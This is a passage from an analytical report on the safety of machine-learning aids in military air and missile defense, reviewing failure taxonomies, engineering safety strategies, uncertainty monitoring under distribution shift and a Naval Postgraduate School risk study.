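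The last reason is the teaming of people and machines. Operators need to trust the system to the right degree, and the right amount of automation depends on how much risk a commander will accept. Operators can weigh their options if there is time, but Johnson and colleagues write that the defense may have to make engagement decisions in a more automated mode if time is very short.

### Three groups of failure modes

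A poster from the study sorts the failure modes into faulty recommendations, trouble between operator and machine, and attack by an adversary.

Faulty recommendations may be biased, skewed or uncertain. The poster does not define the difference between "biased" and "skewed". If a classifier leans toward the label "hostile", one analyst might call it biased and another might call it skewed, so separate counts of the two would mean little.

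Operators may distrust the system, trust it too much, ignore it, misunderstand its output or introduce errors of their own. Distrust and excessive trust need opposite remedies, because a crew that rejects good advice needs to see the classifier's successes, while one that approves everything needs to see the classifier's mistakes. Johnson and colleagues also list three cases in which the system detects an operator's error, fatigue or misuse, though these look more like safeguards than failures.

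An adversary may take control of the system, corrupt it, jam it, shut it down or gain access to its information. If the adversary steals information, the system may still work perfectly, so the theft, though serious, is not a failure mode in the usual sense of something an outside observer could see going wrong.

The survey drone could belong to two of these groups. If an operator approved the shot, the system made a faulty recommendation and the operator trusted it too much. Johnson adds a separate entry to the 2022 list for poor decisions that the system makes by itself in automatic mode.

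### Root causes before and after deployment

Johnson divides the root causes into those from design, development and testing and those from operations and upkeep. The invented examples below apply them to the gun.

| Period | Root cause | Example at the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Incomplete data | The training pictures include no flights at dusk |
| Before | Missing rare examples | No picture shows a friendly drone with a damaged wing |
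| Before | Biased data | Nearly all the hostile drones pictured are one popular model |
| Before | Corrupted data | A storage fault has garbled some of the pictures |
| Before | Mislabeled or misassociated data | A friendly drone carries the label "hostile", or another object's radar track |
| Before | Poor data collection | The photographer took every picture from one spot |
| Before | Weak validation | Nobody has decided how much training data is enough |
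| Before | Underfitting | The model is too simple and does badly even on its training pictures |
| Before | Wrong cost function | Training counts a friendly drone labeled hostile as no worse than a gull labeled hostile |
| Before | Wrong algorithm | The developers chose a type of model that does not suit the task |
| After | Uncertain or erroneous operational data | Rain on the lens blurs the picture |
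| After | Corrupted operational data | A damaged cable cuts off part of each picture |
| After | Prediction error | The classifier outputs a wrong label |
| After | Overwhelming complexity | Forty objects arrive together and the tracker confuses them |
| After | Lack of explainability | The operator cannot find out why an object got its label |
| After | Trust issues | The crew stops looking at the classifier's labels |
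| After | Operator error | The operator selects the wrong mode |
| After | Overfitting | The model fits its training pictures closely and does badly on new ones |
| After | Adversarial attack | An enemy hacks the gun, feeds it false data or uses a decoy |

The taxonomy lists overfitting under operations, although it arises in training, when the procedure adjusts the model to accidental details of the training pictures, such as a particular cloud. The crew notices only when new pictures lack those details. Developers can often catch it before deployment by comparing error rates. A classifier that gets 0.5 percent of its training pictures wrong but 9 percent of the held-back ones has probably overfitted. Green, a Navy safety engineer who reuses the list under the heading "causal factors", also keeps overfitting in the column for operations.

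Johnson may have sorted the causes by when their symptoms appear, but that would explain only some of the placements. It would explain why underfitting and overfitting are in different columns, since only underfitting raises the error rate in training. It would not explain why biased training data is in the first column, because biased data need not raise the error rate in training.

Other entries raise similar doubts. Developers largely determine whether a system lacks explainability when they choose the type of model. Hackers can attack by poisoning data during development as well as in operation, as Johnson points out in the 2021 paper. "Prediction error" is more another name for faulty recommendations than a cause of them. Operator error appears among both the failure modes and the root causes, so an investigator could name it as its own cause and end the investigation there.

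The operations column has no entry for a world that has changed since training, and the survey drone may be such a case. If the army bought the drone after the developers had collected their pictures, the data may have been complete at the time. "Uncertain or erroneous operational data" does not fit, because the camera's picture of the drone was sharp and accurate. The omission is surprising, since Johnson warns elsewhere that the threats a system faces will keep changing.

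An investigator could fix the division by recording both when each cause arose and when somebody could first have detected it. Overfitting arises in training, and a test on held-back pictures can detect it. The survey drone became a problem when it joined the base's traffic, and anyone could have detected the problem that day by comparing the base's aircraft with the training pictures. The two dates would also help identify who could have acted.

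### Where the four strategies come from

Johnson's four mitigation strategies predate the taxonomy and come from ordinary engineering. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) described four principles common to many fields: inherently safe design, safety factors, feedback that shuts a machine down when something fails, and multiple independent barriers. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and grouped them under the four headings Johnson uses: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. This grouping has no separate heading for independent barriers.

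Both works rely on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. Probabilities are known under risk, as in roulette, but not under uncertainty, as in choosing between two dinner parties. Hansson argues that engineers need protection against uncertainty too, and imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An analysis shows lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis could be wrong and a calculation can hardly correct for its own mistakes.

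*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies this to trained models. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, defines safety as the reduction of risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could obtain in principle, even if doing so would be impractical. An unwanted event counts as harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold.

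Standard training deals with the first half of this definition. For a classifier h, the risk is

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)],

where X is a picture, Y its true label, L the loss from giving X the label h(X), and E the average over everything the classifier will meet. Developers do not know what it will meet, so they minimize the average loss on m training pictures instead:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

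With enough pictures, the second quantity approaches the first, provided that the pictures come from the same distribution as the objects the gun will encounter. Varshney first objects that they may not, and that developers may be unable to find out the true distribution. Even if the distribution is right, some objects may be so rare that the training set contains no examples of them. The classifier's output for those objects then depends on the assumptions built into the type of model, not on evidence.

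Varshney also points out that a low average error rate can still leave someone who relies on only a few predictions with a high one. If the gun has a 1 percent chance of wrongly firing on any friendly flight and there are ten flights this month, the chance of at least one wrong shot is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, and one wrong shot would make the month's error rate 10 percent. Finally, the loss L is usually an abstract count of errors, in which an error involving a seagull has the same weight as one involving an aircraft.

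Varshney observes that applications where errors do serious harm also tend to have the most uncertainty. A news site can test its software on billions of clicks, while a medical model may serve only a handful of patients. A gun that fires a few times a year likewise provides few cases for testing.

### What each strategy involves

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. For trained models, Varshney recommends making them interpretable, so that people can understand how they work, and excluding variables that do not cause the outcome. Johnson adopts both methods.

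*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes an IBM model that predicted which employees would resign within six months. Because the model used rules that people could read, its developers noticed that some rules depended on contracts requiring employees of an acquired company to stay for a fixed time. The pattern was real in the old data but would not last, and the developers might have missed it in an unreadable model. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that generating an explanation afterward for an unreadable model does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses.

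This is still weaker than leaving out the hydrogen, because an interpretable classifier can mislabel a drone and the gun can fire on that label. The method reduces the uncertainty about when that will happen.

A safety reserve is extra capacity. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load that engineers expect. In Varshney's version for trained models, the developers list the conditions they are unsure about and choose a model whose performance never falls far below the best possible. If θ stands for a condition and R*(θ) for the lowest risk that any model could achieve under it, they minimize

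max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)],

or the same expression with a ratio in place of the difference. Suppose that the gun's developers are unsure how often it will be foggy, and have two classifiers with these error rates:

| | Clear days | Foggy days |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1% | 4% |
| Classifier A | 1% | 12% |
| Classifier B | 2% | 5% |

If 95 percent of days are clear, A has a lower average error than B (1.55 percent versus 2.15 percent), so standard training would favor A. But A's error in fog is eight points above the lowest possible, while B's error is never more than one point above it, so a developer who wanted a reserve would choose B.

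Johnson keeps the term "reserves" but changes its meaning. On the study's poster, Johnson and colleagues achieve reserves by checking that training data are accurate, representative, sufficient and free of bias, and by allowing enough time and resources for training. These are good practices, but they are not reserves. A bridge builder who has tested the steel still makes the bridge stronger than the calculations require, in case they are wrong. Hansson lists faulty theory, unknown ways of failing and human error among the things that safety factors guard against. Checking the data gives little protection against problems that the checkers have not thought of.

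Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it stops working as intended, like a train that brakes when its driver lets go of the handle. Varshney's main example for trained models is the reject option, in which the software gives no label and passes the case to a person. Johnson's methods for safe fail are manual override, explainable output and metacognition.

A safe state is harder to find for a gun than for a train, because a gun that holds fire during a real attack has also failed. The designer therefore has to choose a default based on which mistake is worse, and that may change when an attack begins.

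Procedural safeguards are measures outside the design, such as audits, training, posted warnings and continuing evaluation. Varshney also recommends open source code and open data, so that outsiders can look for hazards. Armed forces can seldom publish their training data. In the 2021 paper, Johnson describes plans for a partial substitute, a central Navy library that would index, validate and audit data sets and give authorized developers secure access to them.

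### Metacognition

Johnson develops metacognition further than the other methods. The term comes from psychology, where it means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Shakarian's *Toward Artificial Metacognition* describes attempts to build this ability into AI systems as an emerging research trend. Johnson writes of "self-awareness", but the proposal amounts to a second piece of software that monitors the first, and it does not require a machine to be self-aware.

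Johnson lists 14 capabilities for the monitor. It would estimate the uncertainty of the system's knowledge and outputs, detect anomalies and unfamiliar situations, judge how complex a situation is, predict failures, and keep a memory of past ones. When it found a problem, it would alert the operator and return the system to manual operation. The same method might reveal tampering by an enemy. These capabilities are requirements, and a designer would still have to find a technique that meets each one.

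The simplest monitor for the gun would convert the classifier's three scores into percentages and treat the highest as its confidence. If that confidence is below a threshold, say 90 percent, the gun does not fire and the operator decides. A higher threshold reduces wrong shots but interrupts the operator more often.

This works for an object that looks partly like a hostile drone and partly like a friendly one, but it may not work for the survey drone. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label, and is usually least confident near the borders. Varshney explains that this is reasonable where training pictures are plentiful, because the borders run through places where the types look alike. Where there are no training pictures, the position of a border is close to arbitrary, and so is an object's distance from it. The survey drone's picture could fall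 deep inside the "hostile" region and receive a confidence of 98 percent, in which case the monitor would not intervene.

Varshney proposes sending every object with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever the classifier's confidence. The monitor then has to measure rarity, for instance by comparing a new picture with the training pictures. That is a better test for the survey drone, but the result depends on what the software compares. The survey drone might be close to the birds if the software compares outlines, but close to the hostile drones if it compares the glint of the wings.

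A correct alarm is useful only if someone has time to respond. Suppose 20 objects will arrive in 30 seconds, and the monitor passes five of them to an operator who needs ten seconds for each. The operator has time for only three, so the other two arrive before the operator gets to them. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that handing over to a person suits only applications with enough time. At the scale of milliseconds, they see no option except a device that stops the system in a reasonable way.

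Johnson's recommendations are therefore in tension. Johnson favors more automation when time is short, which is likely during a complex attack. A monitor would also detect the most unfamiliar situations during such an attack and try to hand the most decisions back to an operator, but Johnson's diagram of a fully autonomous system has no operator.

Even with enough time, the operator may not be ready. Kroll and Berzins list reasons people often supervise automation badly, including confusion about which mode the system is in, fatigue from repeated alarms, and skills that fade through lack of practice. A monitor that works well makes the loss of skill worse because it gives the operator only the hard cases, after months in which the classifier handled the easy ones that would have provided practice.

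### Uncertainty estimates under distribution shift

Metacognition depends on whether a system's estimates of its own uncertainty stay accurate when conditions change. Researchers have tested this on many kinds of data, usually by measuring *calibration*. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

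*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that, until recently, calibration research mostly used test data from the same source as the data used for calibration. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls good results on such data a weak predictor of behavior under unfamiliar conditions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested common corrections on models that classify satellite images. One, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by a single number. In heavy cloud it barely changed one model's calibration error, which was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after, because the number was chosen on clean images and so contained no information about clouds. Averaging several models helped somewhat. A final layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method, roughly halved the overconfidence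 in heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

The reject option also becomes less reliable under distribution shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that can decline to answer, using digitally distorted photographs and tissue images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the shift grew, the classifiers became worse at choosing which cases to decline, and the study describes them as "over-confidently wrong". In the gun, the monitor would then pass easy objects to the operator and leave hard ones to the classifier.

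Some methods, such as conformal prediction, give a range of values or a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the true answer at a stated rate. The basic guarantee holds only if new data resemble the calibration data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports that the ranges from conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6 percent of the time on familiar data from all seven engineering data sets tested. That rate fell under mild shift away from the calibration data and collapsed under severe shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern for distorted photographs. Versions designed for shift did better than the standard one but still got worse as distortion increased. Their users must also decide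 in advance how much shift to allow for, which the gun's developers could not easily have done for a drone they had never heard of.

Better methods are appearing. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method with lower calibration error than most of its rivals at every level of distortion tested. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports better ways to decide when image and text classifiers should decline to answer. These results only compare methods with each other, so a method that beats its rivals may still be too unreliable to control a gun.

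*Know When to Abstain* also distinguishes shifts in which the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same from shifts in which objects appear that fit none of the labels. The survey drone is an example of the first kind, because the correct label, "friendly drone", was available. A helicopter is an example of the second. According to the paper, the first kind has been studied less for classifiers that may decline to answer.

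None of these experiments involved a weapon, and many used artificial distortions that are easier to grade than real changes at a base. *ShiftGuard* (2026) points out that accuracy can change even on a new test set that researchers collected by nominally the same process. A program office that relies on a monitor should therefore test it on aircraft, weather and camera positions that the developers deliberately left out of training, and should count how often it fails to raise an alert when the classifier is wrong.

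### The four strategies at the gun

One measure of each kind shows how differently the strategies would have treated the survey drone.

| Strategy | Measure | Would it have saved the survey drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Remove the background from every picture, so that the classifier cannot use the scenery as a clue | Probably not, since the drone itself was unfamiliar |
| Safety reserves | Forbid firing in the friendly flight corridor and for 300 meters on either side | Yes, if the drone stayed within that area |
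| Safe fail | Hold fire and alert the operator when an object differs from all the training pictures | Only if the monitor detected the difference and the operator recognized the drone |
| Procedural safeguards | Test the classifier on photographs of every new aircraft before it flies near the gun | Yes, if the survey team reported its purchase and the crew acted on the result |

The extra 300 meters are a reserve in Hansson's sense. They allow for navigation errors and work no matter how badly the classifier performs. Johnson's kind of reserve, a check of the training data, would have helped only if the army already owned the drone when the developers made the check. One drawback of the wide no-fire zone is that an enemy who learns where it is will fly through it.

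The measures protect the drone best when they do not share a weakness. If the monitor learned from the same pictures as the classifier, one gap in those pictures could defeat both. The corridor and the test on new aircraft depend instead on where pilots fly and whether people report what they buy. The independent barriers in Hansson's earlier list are valuable for this reason. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half the people aboard because its watertight compartments seemed to make more lifeboats unnecessary. A commander who dropped the test on new aircraft because the gun had a monitor would make the same mistake.

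## The taxonomy tried on air and missile defense

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of classification by rating the risks and proposing remedies. It covers battle management aids, which are programs that help crews make decisions when defending against aircraft and missiles. Five master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School wrote it, with Johnson as their adviser. Two worked for the Missile Defense Agency and two for the Army, and the fifth was a Marine Corps pilot.

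The aids they had in mind did not exist yet, so they had no accidents to sort or software to test. They imagined how crews would use such an aid, listed what could go wrong, rated each failure and proposed remedies. They reprinted Johnson's lists of failure modes and root causes, but sorted their own findings into four broader types. The study therefore tests those four types more than it tests Johnson's full taxonomy.

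### Four steps and four types of failure

The team divided an engagement into four steps. In *sense*, sensors detect, track and identify a threat. In *communicate*, the aid and the crew work out what to do. In *engage*, they select a weapon and launch an interceptor. In *kill assessment*, the sensors and the aid check whether the interceptor destroyed the threat, and the sequence restarts if it did not.

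The team listed 30 safety concerns across these steps and gave each at least one type.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | A system, or the link between two systems, fails to work | A launcher malfunctions |
| AI programming | The AI's programming contains an error | The aid identifies a hostile object as harmless |
| Human-machine interaction | A user goes wrong in dealing with the system | An operator misinterprets the display |
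| Adversarial attack | An enemy attacks or manipulates the system | A hacker enters the command network |

Going through an engagement step by step produced concerns that a general list of AI failures would probably miss. The aid could mistake a miss for a kill, so nobody fires again. Kill assessment could take too long for a second shot, or an interceptor could be slow to come online. These concerns are specific enough that a radar or missile designer could give an engineer a useful answer to any of them. The *engage* step also led the team to suggest a manual override for future designs, but the override is not among the study's remedies, even though Johnson includes it under safe fail.

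### Three invented battles

In the first scenario, an intercontinental missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the United States. The aid recommends one response, but the commanders' written procedures lead them to another, and they distrust the aid. In the second, a drone swarm attacks a destroyer whose aid has learned to treat swarms as harmless. In the third, two aids disagree over the defense of an airfield. The higher-level aid recommends dealing with enemy bombers, while the local one prioritizes the cruise missiles the bombers have launched.

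Cruz and colleagues treat the disagreement over the ballistic missile as a failure, but they give no reason to think the aid's plan was better than the commanders'. One of their main remedies is to program the aid to follow the same procedures as the crew and to update both together. That would remove most disagreements, but an aid that always follows the procedures offers little beyond speed.

The failure modes in the scenarios don't include the opposite mistake, trusting the aid too much. Johnson's list includes it, and the team discusses it in the conclusions, citing the USS *Vincennes* as a case of overconfidence in a system. The analysis found distrust because the team had written a scenario about it. The team could have found the omission in a few minutes by comparing its finished list with Johnson's.

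The team calls the airfield problem "bias", but another of its own failure modes, "insufficient protocol for non-concurrence", describes the problem much better. The team takes the term "bias" from research on decision trees, where an algorithm that finds a small tree good enough for its training data may never consider a larger one. At the airfield, the two aids can disagree without either being biased, because the missiles are the more urgent threat but the bombers may be able to launch more. Nobody has decided which aid prevails when they disagree.

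### The swarm, from hazard to remedy

In the second scenario, the destroyer is patrolling contested waters. Its aid has observed several drone swarms, all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. A much smaller swarm then approaches, the aid does not recognize it as a threat, and the drones attack.

The team works backward from the attack to two hazards that could have allowed it. The aid could have misidentified the swarm, or it could have identified the swarm correctly but recommended an ineffective response. The first six failure modes below lead to misidentification, and the last three lead to an ineffective response.

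| Failure mode | Type | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty base algorithms | AI programming | Medium low | Critical | Moderate | Proper, up-to-date algorithms |
| Outdated data on enemy tactics | AI programming | Medium | Serious | Moderate | Monthly updates |
| Training data leaks to the enemy | AI programming, adversarial | Low | Critical | Moderate | Encryption, firewall, access limits |
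| Meaningless patterns used | AI programming | Medium high | Critical | High | "Programming to use proper algorithms" |
| Training data lost or overwritten | Operational, AI programming | Low | Moderate | Low | Backups |
| Wrong priority between new data and training data | Operational, AI programming | Medium low | Serious | Moderate | "Programming to properly prioritize" |
| Outdated data on enemy forces | AI programming, adversarial | Medium | Serious | Moderate | Monthly updates |
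| Late engagement response | Operational | Medium high | Serious | High | Response time standards |
| Ineffective engagement recommended | AI programming | High | Critical | High | "Programming of proper algorithms and prioritization" |

"Meaningless patterns" fits the story best. The aid has learned that swarms near the ship are harmless, which was true of every swarm it had observed. The team rates the likelihood medium high because the aid lacked the right data, and the impact critical because lives are at stake. But the remedy concerns algorithms rather than data, and even a good algorithm will learn that swarms are harmless if its data includes only harmless ones.

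The team also recommends regular updates, which could make things worse. Until the attack comes, each update adds more harmless swarms to the data and makes the aid more confident that swarms are harmless. Cruz and colleagues describe how an enemy could exploit this by sending harmless swarms to train the aid to ignore them, then a hostile swarm of similar size. This is probably the most interesting threat in the study, but the study doesn't list it as a separate failure mode. The two entries typed as adversarial concern leaked data and outdated data, and a firewall can't prevent an enemy from flying harmless drones in plain view to mislead the aid.

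The team considers a second mishap, in which the ship fires on harmless drones. It suggests that this may not be a safety concern in itself, but could provoke an enemy attack. Under the DoD directive, however, it could be an unintended engagement. The team then rates misidentification as a single hazard. Engineers need separate ratings for mistaking hostile drones for harmless ones and the reverse, because making the aid quicker to label a swarm hostile will reduce missed attacks but increase the number of harmless drones it recommends shooting.

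### What the counts mean

The study's final comparison has 29 failure modes: 13 from the ballistic missile scenario, nine from the swarm and seven from the airfield. Fourteen of them have more than one type. Thirteen have two types, and one (a delayed decision by an operator faced with conflicting recommendations) has three.

| Type | Failure modes with this type | With this type only |
|---|---|---|
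| Operational | 19 | 7 |
| AI programming | 15 | 7 |
| Human-machine interaction | 8 | 1 |
| Adversarial attack | 2 | 0 |

The team draws conclusions from the counts, for example that operational and AI programming failures are the most common. But the counts depend on how finely the team divided each subject, not on how often anything would fail. If the team had split "limited training" into one entry for officers and another for enlisted crew, human-machine interaction would have gained an entry, but the crew would be no less reliable.

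The team also gave different types to failures that are nearly the same. When an aid updates its recommendation too late, they classed the failure as operational in the airfield scenario but as both operational and AI programming in the missile scenario. They classed outdated data on enemy tactics as AI programming, but outdated data on enemy forces as both AI programming and adversarial. Here the fault is in the taxonomy, which has no rule for choosing between types. The "operational" type is especially broad, covering both a broken launcher and unrevised written procedures.

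The four steps sort the failures even less well. All 29 failure modes involve the *communicate* step, and Cruz and colleagues conclude from this that communication is imperative. But they define that step to include nearly all of the decision-making, such as estimating a missile's impact, ranking threats and choosing a response, so an aid that receives perfect information and calculates the wrong answer has a "communicate" failure. Separate steps for passing information and deciding might have helped a designer see where to look.

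### Ratings that do not agree

The team rated each failure mode's likelihood and impact on five-level scales and combined them into low, moderate or high risk. It acknowledged that nobody could quantify these risks for hypothetical systems, so it relied on its members' experience and recommended quantitative analysis once real aids exist. This is a reasonable start, but the ratings conflict with each other.

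| Scenario | Overall rating in the risk analysis | Description in the conclusions | Likelihood × severity in the conclusions | Severity in the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the aid | Moderate | Medium likelihood, minor impact | 2 × 4 | 2 |
| Swarm and training data | High | Medium likelihood, severe impact | 3 × 4 | 3 |
| Aids that disagree | High | Low likelihood, serious consequences | 4 × 4 | 4 |

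The severity of distrust changes from minor to severe within the conclusions, and the likelihood of disagreement between aids changes from low to medium high. The final matrix gives the three risks severities of 2, 3 and 4, which are their likelihoods in the text, so somebody probably swapped the axes. The third risk is also called "bias / focus drift", although the team discusses drift (a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs) under the swarm scenario.

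Individual ratings have similar problems. An error in calculating what to do after a misfire is rated high risk in the detailed analysis but moderate in the summary. Failure to provide a timely recommendation appears in both the low-risk and high-risk lists in the summary. These look like editing mistakes, but in a real program a wrong rating could send the decision to accept a risk to the wrong official.

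The team says it averaged the ratings to get each scenario's overall risk, but gives no formula. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the averages are about 2.1 for the missile, 2.2 for the swarm and 2.6 for the airfield. On that scale the swarm is a moderate risk, not a high one. Averaging is also a poor method, because a team could lower a scenario's overall risk by adding trivial failure modes.

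A more serious problem is that the likelihood ratings rest on different assumptions. In the airfield scenario, the team rates some failures highly likely because nobody programmed the higher-level aid to handle disagreement from other systems. It rates another medium low because the aids would be programmed to work together, which assumes that engineers have already fixed the defect behind the first ratings. In the swarm scenario, the team rates faulty algorithms fairly unlikely because the navy would field the correct ones. Comparing these ratings mainly shows which remedies the team took for granted. A rule to rate every failure before any remedy, and then again afterward, would have prevented this, but no choice of categories would have.

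Even in 2021, researchers could measure some likelihoods, at least in simulation. Johnson's 2022 slides summarize a thesis by Daniel Edwards, another student at the school, who simulated a ship using a laser against drone swarms. The ship won 66 percent of 161 runs when it shot at the closest drone first, and 89 percent of 112 runs when it shot at the armed drone first. Edwards also trained three models to predict who would win. On 34 runs with the better tactic, they were right 97, 94 and 79 percent of the time. The weakest model may have done worse than always predicting a win, which would have been right in 89 percent of all 112 runs with that tactic. Each model wrongly predicted a win in one to three of the 34 runs, which is the mistake a crew would care about most. Figures from so few runs are crude and hold only inside the simulation, but another team can repeat the runs and correct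 the figures.

### A framework for information security

The rating process came from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards institute's guide to managing security and privacy. Pillitteri (2019), in *The Next Generation Risk Management Framework (RMF 2.0)*, explains that users categorize a system's security needs, select and assess controls, authorize the system and keep monitoring it. The US armed forces used this process for their information systems, and the team had years of experience with it.

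Before turning to the scenarios, the team rated ten hazards common to computer systems, including natural disasters, power loss, insider threats and encryption failure. This helps to explain why the remedies include general protections such as backup sites, uninterruptible power supplies, firewalls, audits and staff vetting. A missile defense system needs these protections too, since an insider who altered its training data could do enormous harm.

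But security measures protect a system mainly against tampering, theft and loss, and nobody tampered with the destroyer's aid. Even with a perfect firewall, a vetted crew and daily backups, it could still have ignored the swarm, because none of these would have filled the gap in its training data.

The team knew the military's system safety standard and used it to trace failures back from a mishap. If it had also used the standard's software categories, it could have avoided guessing at likelihoods. An aid that displays information a crew must act on at once falls in the second control category. Because a mishap could kill people, the aid's software criticality index is 1, which requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety tests. Some of these tasks are poorly suited to trained models, but each gives an engineer something specific to do.

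The security process has changed since the study. In September 2025, the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for DoD, announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that the construct replaces the earlier framework and emphasizes automation and continuous monitoring. It is still meant for cyber defense, so a team repeating the study today would need a separate method for safety.

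### What an engineer could do with "Programming"

The three scenarios contain 31 rated entries, because two of the 29 failure modes each appear under two hazards. The team's summary of remedies lists "Programming" for 18 of these entries. Another common remedy, for the years after deployment, is "Updates to algorithms". An engineer given either instruction would not know what to change or how to tell when the work is finished.

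The remedies are most specific for the risks in which AI matters least. The team proposes a device that an engineer can buy and test to deal with a power cut. To address the risk that an aid recommends the wrong forces, the team proposes algorithms that can accommodate several recommendations, but it doesn't say how the aid should choose among them.

The taxonomy is partly to blame for this, because its "AI programming" category combines problems that Johnson keeps separate, such as missing examples, wrong labels and a wrong cost function. Different people have to collect the missing examples, correct the labels and change the cost function. Someone who knows only that a failure belongs to "AI programming" can hardly recommend anything more precise than better programming. Still, the team had Johnson's root causes in its own report and could have looked up each failure there before choosing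 a remedy.

A usable remedy for the swarm would give the engineer a specific task and a test that the aid could fail. For example, the developers could add simulated attacks by swarms of many sizes to the training data and keep some sizes out for testing. The aid would have to alert the crew to any swarm unlike those it was trained on. Before the ship sails, testers would run 300 simulated attacks using the sizes they kept out, and the aid would have to miss none of them. By the rule used earlier for the counter-drone gun, passing would show with 95 percent confidence that the aid misses fewer than about 1 percent of such attacks, provided that real ones resemble the simulations. The numbers in this example are invented.

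A few of the team's remedies come close to this. One requires the aid to recalculate its recommendation from the latest information if the crew does not respond within a set time. An engineer could build and test that once someone chose the time limit. The team also wants the aid to take the crew's own recommendation into account. That is a concrete design choice too, but an aid that adjusts to the crew's opinion is no longer an independent check on it.

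Cruz and colleagues also assigned each remedy to one or more phases of a weapon's development and use. Standards and procedures mostly come first, programming follows during development, and audits, updates and refresher training continue in service. Cruz and colleagues judged that engineers could mitigate most of the risks before deployment, and that mitigating risks discovered later would take substantial work. A program manager could use this schedule to budget for safety work before a design exists. The schedule has no separate phase for testing, but Johnson's summary of the study adds one, with independent evaluation at several sites.

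In their report on the wider Navy study, Johnson and colleagues call for more risk analysis of the same scenarios. A second team could begin by sorting the 31 entries into types and rating them, without seeing the first team's answers. If the two teams chose different types, the definitions would need revising. If they agreed on the types but not on the likelihoods, each would have to write down what it had assumed about the aid.

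## CNA's lists of risks to check before a machine is given a decision

Cruz and colleagues often could not tell engineers what to do about the failures they named. CNA, a not-for-profit research center that serves the US Navy, worked on this problem in three studies between 2018 and 2021. Its researchers first mapped where a military can reduce risk, and eventually wrote 565 questions that a program office can turn into contract terms.

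### Control before the moment of firing

*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis 2018) argues that public debate about military AI has concentrated on the wrong risks, such as machines that turn on humanity, and has neglected duller ones, such as overconfident operators and unsuitable tests. It illustrates this with the oil company BP. When Tony Hayward took over in 2007, he promised to put safety first, and his new rules required employees to keep lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis set aside the first kind of risk partly because he thought human-level AI was probably many decades away. That estimate is harder to defend now than it was in 2018, but his account of the duller risks does not depend on it.

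Lewis also thinks that people who want human control over weapons focus too narrowly on the final decision to fire. A military controls its use of force at many earlier points. Commanders state what they want to achieve, planners choose where and how to attack, and rules of engagement limit what troops may do. Before any of that, the military has bought and tested the weapon, written the doctrine for it and trained the crew, all within law and policy. Lewis puts assessment, the study of how operations turned out, at the center of his diagram because its findings can be used to correct all the other steps.

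Lewis's evidence comes from Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, made protecting civilians a priority. Planners began to place snipers in key positions beforehand, which reduced the need for artillery and bombs, and commanders used more surveillance to learn what normal life in an area looked like. Analysts reviewed several hundred incidents and recommended changes for each type of operation. One change fixed a shortcoming that had remained through four versions of the force's tactical guidance. The force harmed fewer civilians over time. Lewis says a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment, because the force had moved some critical tasks to an earlier stage.

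Several things changed at once in Afghanistan, so it is difficult to know how much each contributed, and the mistakes were made by people, not trained models. Still, the lesson applies to the counter-drone gun. The officer who plans the week's flights has days to protect the survey drone and is better placed to do so than an operator with a few seconds and a small image.

Lewis's remedies follow the same order, from purchase to use. Designers should plan for a weapon that cannot communicate with its operators, and should let it draw on data from other systems when no operator can override it. Testers need new methods for systems that may keep changing after the test. Trainers should build what he calls appropriate trust, which is missing when crews refuse a system, rely on it too much, or use it for a job it was not built for. Some units in Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, refused more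 capable equipment and used what they already knew, or went without.

He goes too far, though, in concluding that there is no such thing as an autonomous weapon because every use of force takes place within this larger process. Earlier decisions determine where and when the gun may fire, but they don't correct a wrong label one second before the shot.

### Sorting risks by who can reduce them

A year later, *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019) set out an action plan for the Navy. Lewis complained that safety could look like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics" in the Pentagon's work on AI, and argued that the two need different experts. An ethicist, for example, is not the obvious person to investigate why a gun fired on a friendly aircraft.

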